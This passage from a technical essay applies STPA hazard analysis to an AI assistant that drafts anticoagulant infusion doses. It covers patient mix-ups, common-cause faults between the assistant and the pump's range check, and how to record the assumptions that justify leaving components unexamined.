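The check is much less effective against a plausible dose meant for another patient. Suppose patients A and B both weigh 80 kilograms. A has a clot and needs 160 micrograms per minute. B's latest clotting test shows that B's blood is already clotting too slowly, so B should get no more than 80. If B receives A's dose, the rate is twice B's limit, but the pump allows it because it is below the pump's limit of 200. The hospital could also send clotting results to the pump, but if they came through the same record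 program, they might be A's results too.

The analysts therefore have to go further down for this hazard:

| Level | How B could receive A's dose | Constraint that would prevent it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | The clinician sends A's draft to B's pump. | The pump accepts a draft only if its patient number matches B's wristband. | A draft with B's number that rests on A's data |
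| Application | The record program puts A's clotting result in B's request. | The program rejects any value that does not carry B's number. | Anything that happens after the request leaves the application |
| Serving stack | The stack returns A's answer to B's request. | The application puts a random code in each request and discards any answer that does not repeat it. | Data that the stack keeps from earlier requests |
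| Processors | A fault happens to change B's dose to A's. | None is specific to this case. | Other small errors in the dose |

A constraint at one level can cover faults at another, as the random code does. The application enforces this constraint, which catches swapped answers whether the fault is in the router, the queue or the network. The hospital can require the code without having a diagram of those parts.

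Checking the code in the draft would not catch every mix-up. To save computing time, serving software can keep intermediate results from one request and reuse them for another that begins with the same text. If a bug made it reuse results from patient A's record in a request about patient B, the draft could repeat B's code and still contain A's dose. To deal with this, the analysts have to examine the serving stack, but only to learn what a request can reuse and how the software makes sure that it belongs to the same patient. The hospital probably can't find this out itself, so preventing reuse between patients becomes a requirement on the vendor, which could switch it off altogether.

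The analysts can reasonably stop at the processors. A hardware fault is not especially likely to produce another patient's dose. It could still change patient B's dose from 80 to 90, which is too high for B but far too low for the range check to catch. Diagramming the chip would not show the analysts how to prevent this. They could instead require the vendor to repeat a sample of requests on other hardware, and accept that this will miss some errors.

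Two hazards in the same system can have different stopping points. A drawing that is detailed enough for overdoses may be too coarse for mix-ups, so approving one level of abstraction for the whole analysis makes little sense.

### When the check shares a fault with the assistant

The decision to stop at the clinic for overdoses depends on the range check being independent of the assistant. Some invented figures show how much depends on it. Suppose 1 draft in 10,000 is an overdose, and the check misses 1 overdose in 1,000. If the two are independent, the chance that an overdose gets through is

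1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million drafts.

Now suppose that some overdoses come from a fault that also disables the check. If *q* is the chance that a draft is an overdose, *m* is the chance that a working check misses it, and *s* is the share of overdoses that come from such a common-cause fault, the chance becomes

P = q × [s + (1 − s) × m].

With the same figures for *q* and *m*, this gives:

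| Share of overdoses from a common-cause fault | Overdoses that get through, per 10 million drafts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |

If 5% of overdoses come from a fault that the check shares, about 5 overdoses per million drafts get through, roughly 50 times as many as if the check were independent. A better check that missed only 1 in 10,000 of the other overdoses would lower that rate by only about 2%, while halving the share of common-cause faults would roughly halve it.

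The hospital won't know these numbers, and the most important one, the share of overdoses with a shared fault behind them, is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that this share is below 0.1%, the hospital would need to examine about 3,000 overdoses and find no shared fault behind any of them. At 1 overdose per 10,000 drafts, that would take about 30 million drafts. The analysts therefore have to look for shared parts in the design, so shared software or hardware is a good reason to go down a level.

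Suppose the vendor offers to run the range check on its own servers, so the hospital wouldn't have to change its pumps. On the clinic's drawing, the assistant and the check would still be two boxes. One level down, the analysts would find that both get the weight from the record program, so a weight in pounds would make both wrong. Further down, they might find that both run on the same machine, or that one update can change both. If the check instead runs in the pump and gets the weight from the bed's scale, none of these problems applies, and the analysts can go back to treating the assistant and the check as two boxes.

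A shared part matters only if one fault in it could both cause the hazard and disable the safeguard, so the analysts have to examine each shared part for such a fault. If the pump and its check lose power together, for example, there is no overdose because the pump stops, although a patient with a clot then goes without the drug.

Aircraft engineers search for common causes separately from their main hazard analysis. Graydon and colleagues list three such analyses in the industry's process. In one, engineers go through the aircraft zone by zone to see what equipment sits close together. In another, they work out what particular events, such as a fire, would damage. In the third, they look for single causes that could defeat parts that are supposed to fail independently. STPA analysts could do something similar by listing every safeguard they rely on next to the function it protects, then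 tracing the data, software, equipment and staff that the safeguard and function share.

### Recording why a box stayed closed

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to document important assumptions alongside the control structure. Graydon and colleagues count "assumptions to be checked" among the outputs of a hazard analysis. Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues draw assumptions on the diagram itself, as clouds next to the parts that depend on them. A cloud is hard to overlook, but it has little room for evidence, so a table is useful as well:

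| Closed box | Assumption | Evidence | Changes that reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned component | It asks for the unit when a weight has none. | 300 test records without a unit, and no guesses | A new version of the network, new instructions to it, or a new group of patients |
| Serving stack | It never reuses one patient's data for another. | The vendor's design review, and tests with marked records | New serving software, a new compiler or a different way of storing results |
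| Processors | No fault in them can affect both the assistant and the range check. | An equipment list showing that the check runs in the pump | A new type of processor, or a decision to move the check to a server |
| Pump | It applies the limit to every approval. | The manufacturer's tests, and a trial on the ward | A software update, a replacement scale or a new mode that bypasses the check |

The evidence should be specific enough for readers to see its limits. If the assistant makes no guesses on 300 test records, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the assistant guesses in fewer than 1 in 100 such cases, provided the test records resemble real ones. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 records with no guesses. A statement that the vendor tested unit handling would support neither claim.

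The record should also give the reason for stopping. An analyst might not look inside a component because a higher-level constraint covers it, because another team is studying it with a different method, or because the vendor refused to give access. In the last case, nobody has shown that the component's internals are safe, so the hospital has to add a safeguard, obtain evidence in some other way, or have someone with authority accept the risk.

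Each assumption on the list should refer to the scenarios and requirements that rely on it, so that when it changes, the analysts can go back to those entries and leave the rest alone. For example, a new processor at the vendor might affect the tests of the learned component, since rounding and compiler errors can differ between chips, but it would not affect the wristband check.

A list of changes is of little use if nobody reports them. The hospital knows when it has bought new pumps, but it can't see when the vendor has replaced a compiler, and the vendor may consider that change too routine to mention. The contract should specify which changes the vendor must announce and how long before they take effect. The hospital can also send the assistant the same invented patient records every night and check whether the doses change. It should ignore changes in wording, which can vary with the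 load on the server. If a dose changes and the vendor has announced nothing, the analysts have a reason to examine the inside of the assistant again, although they will not yet know which part changed.
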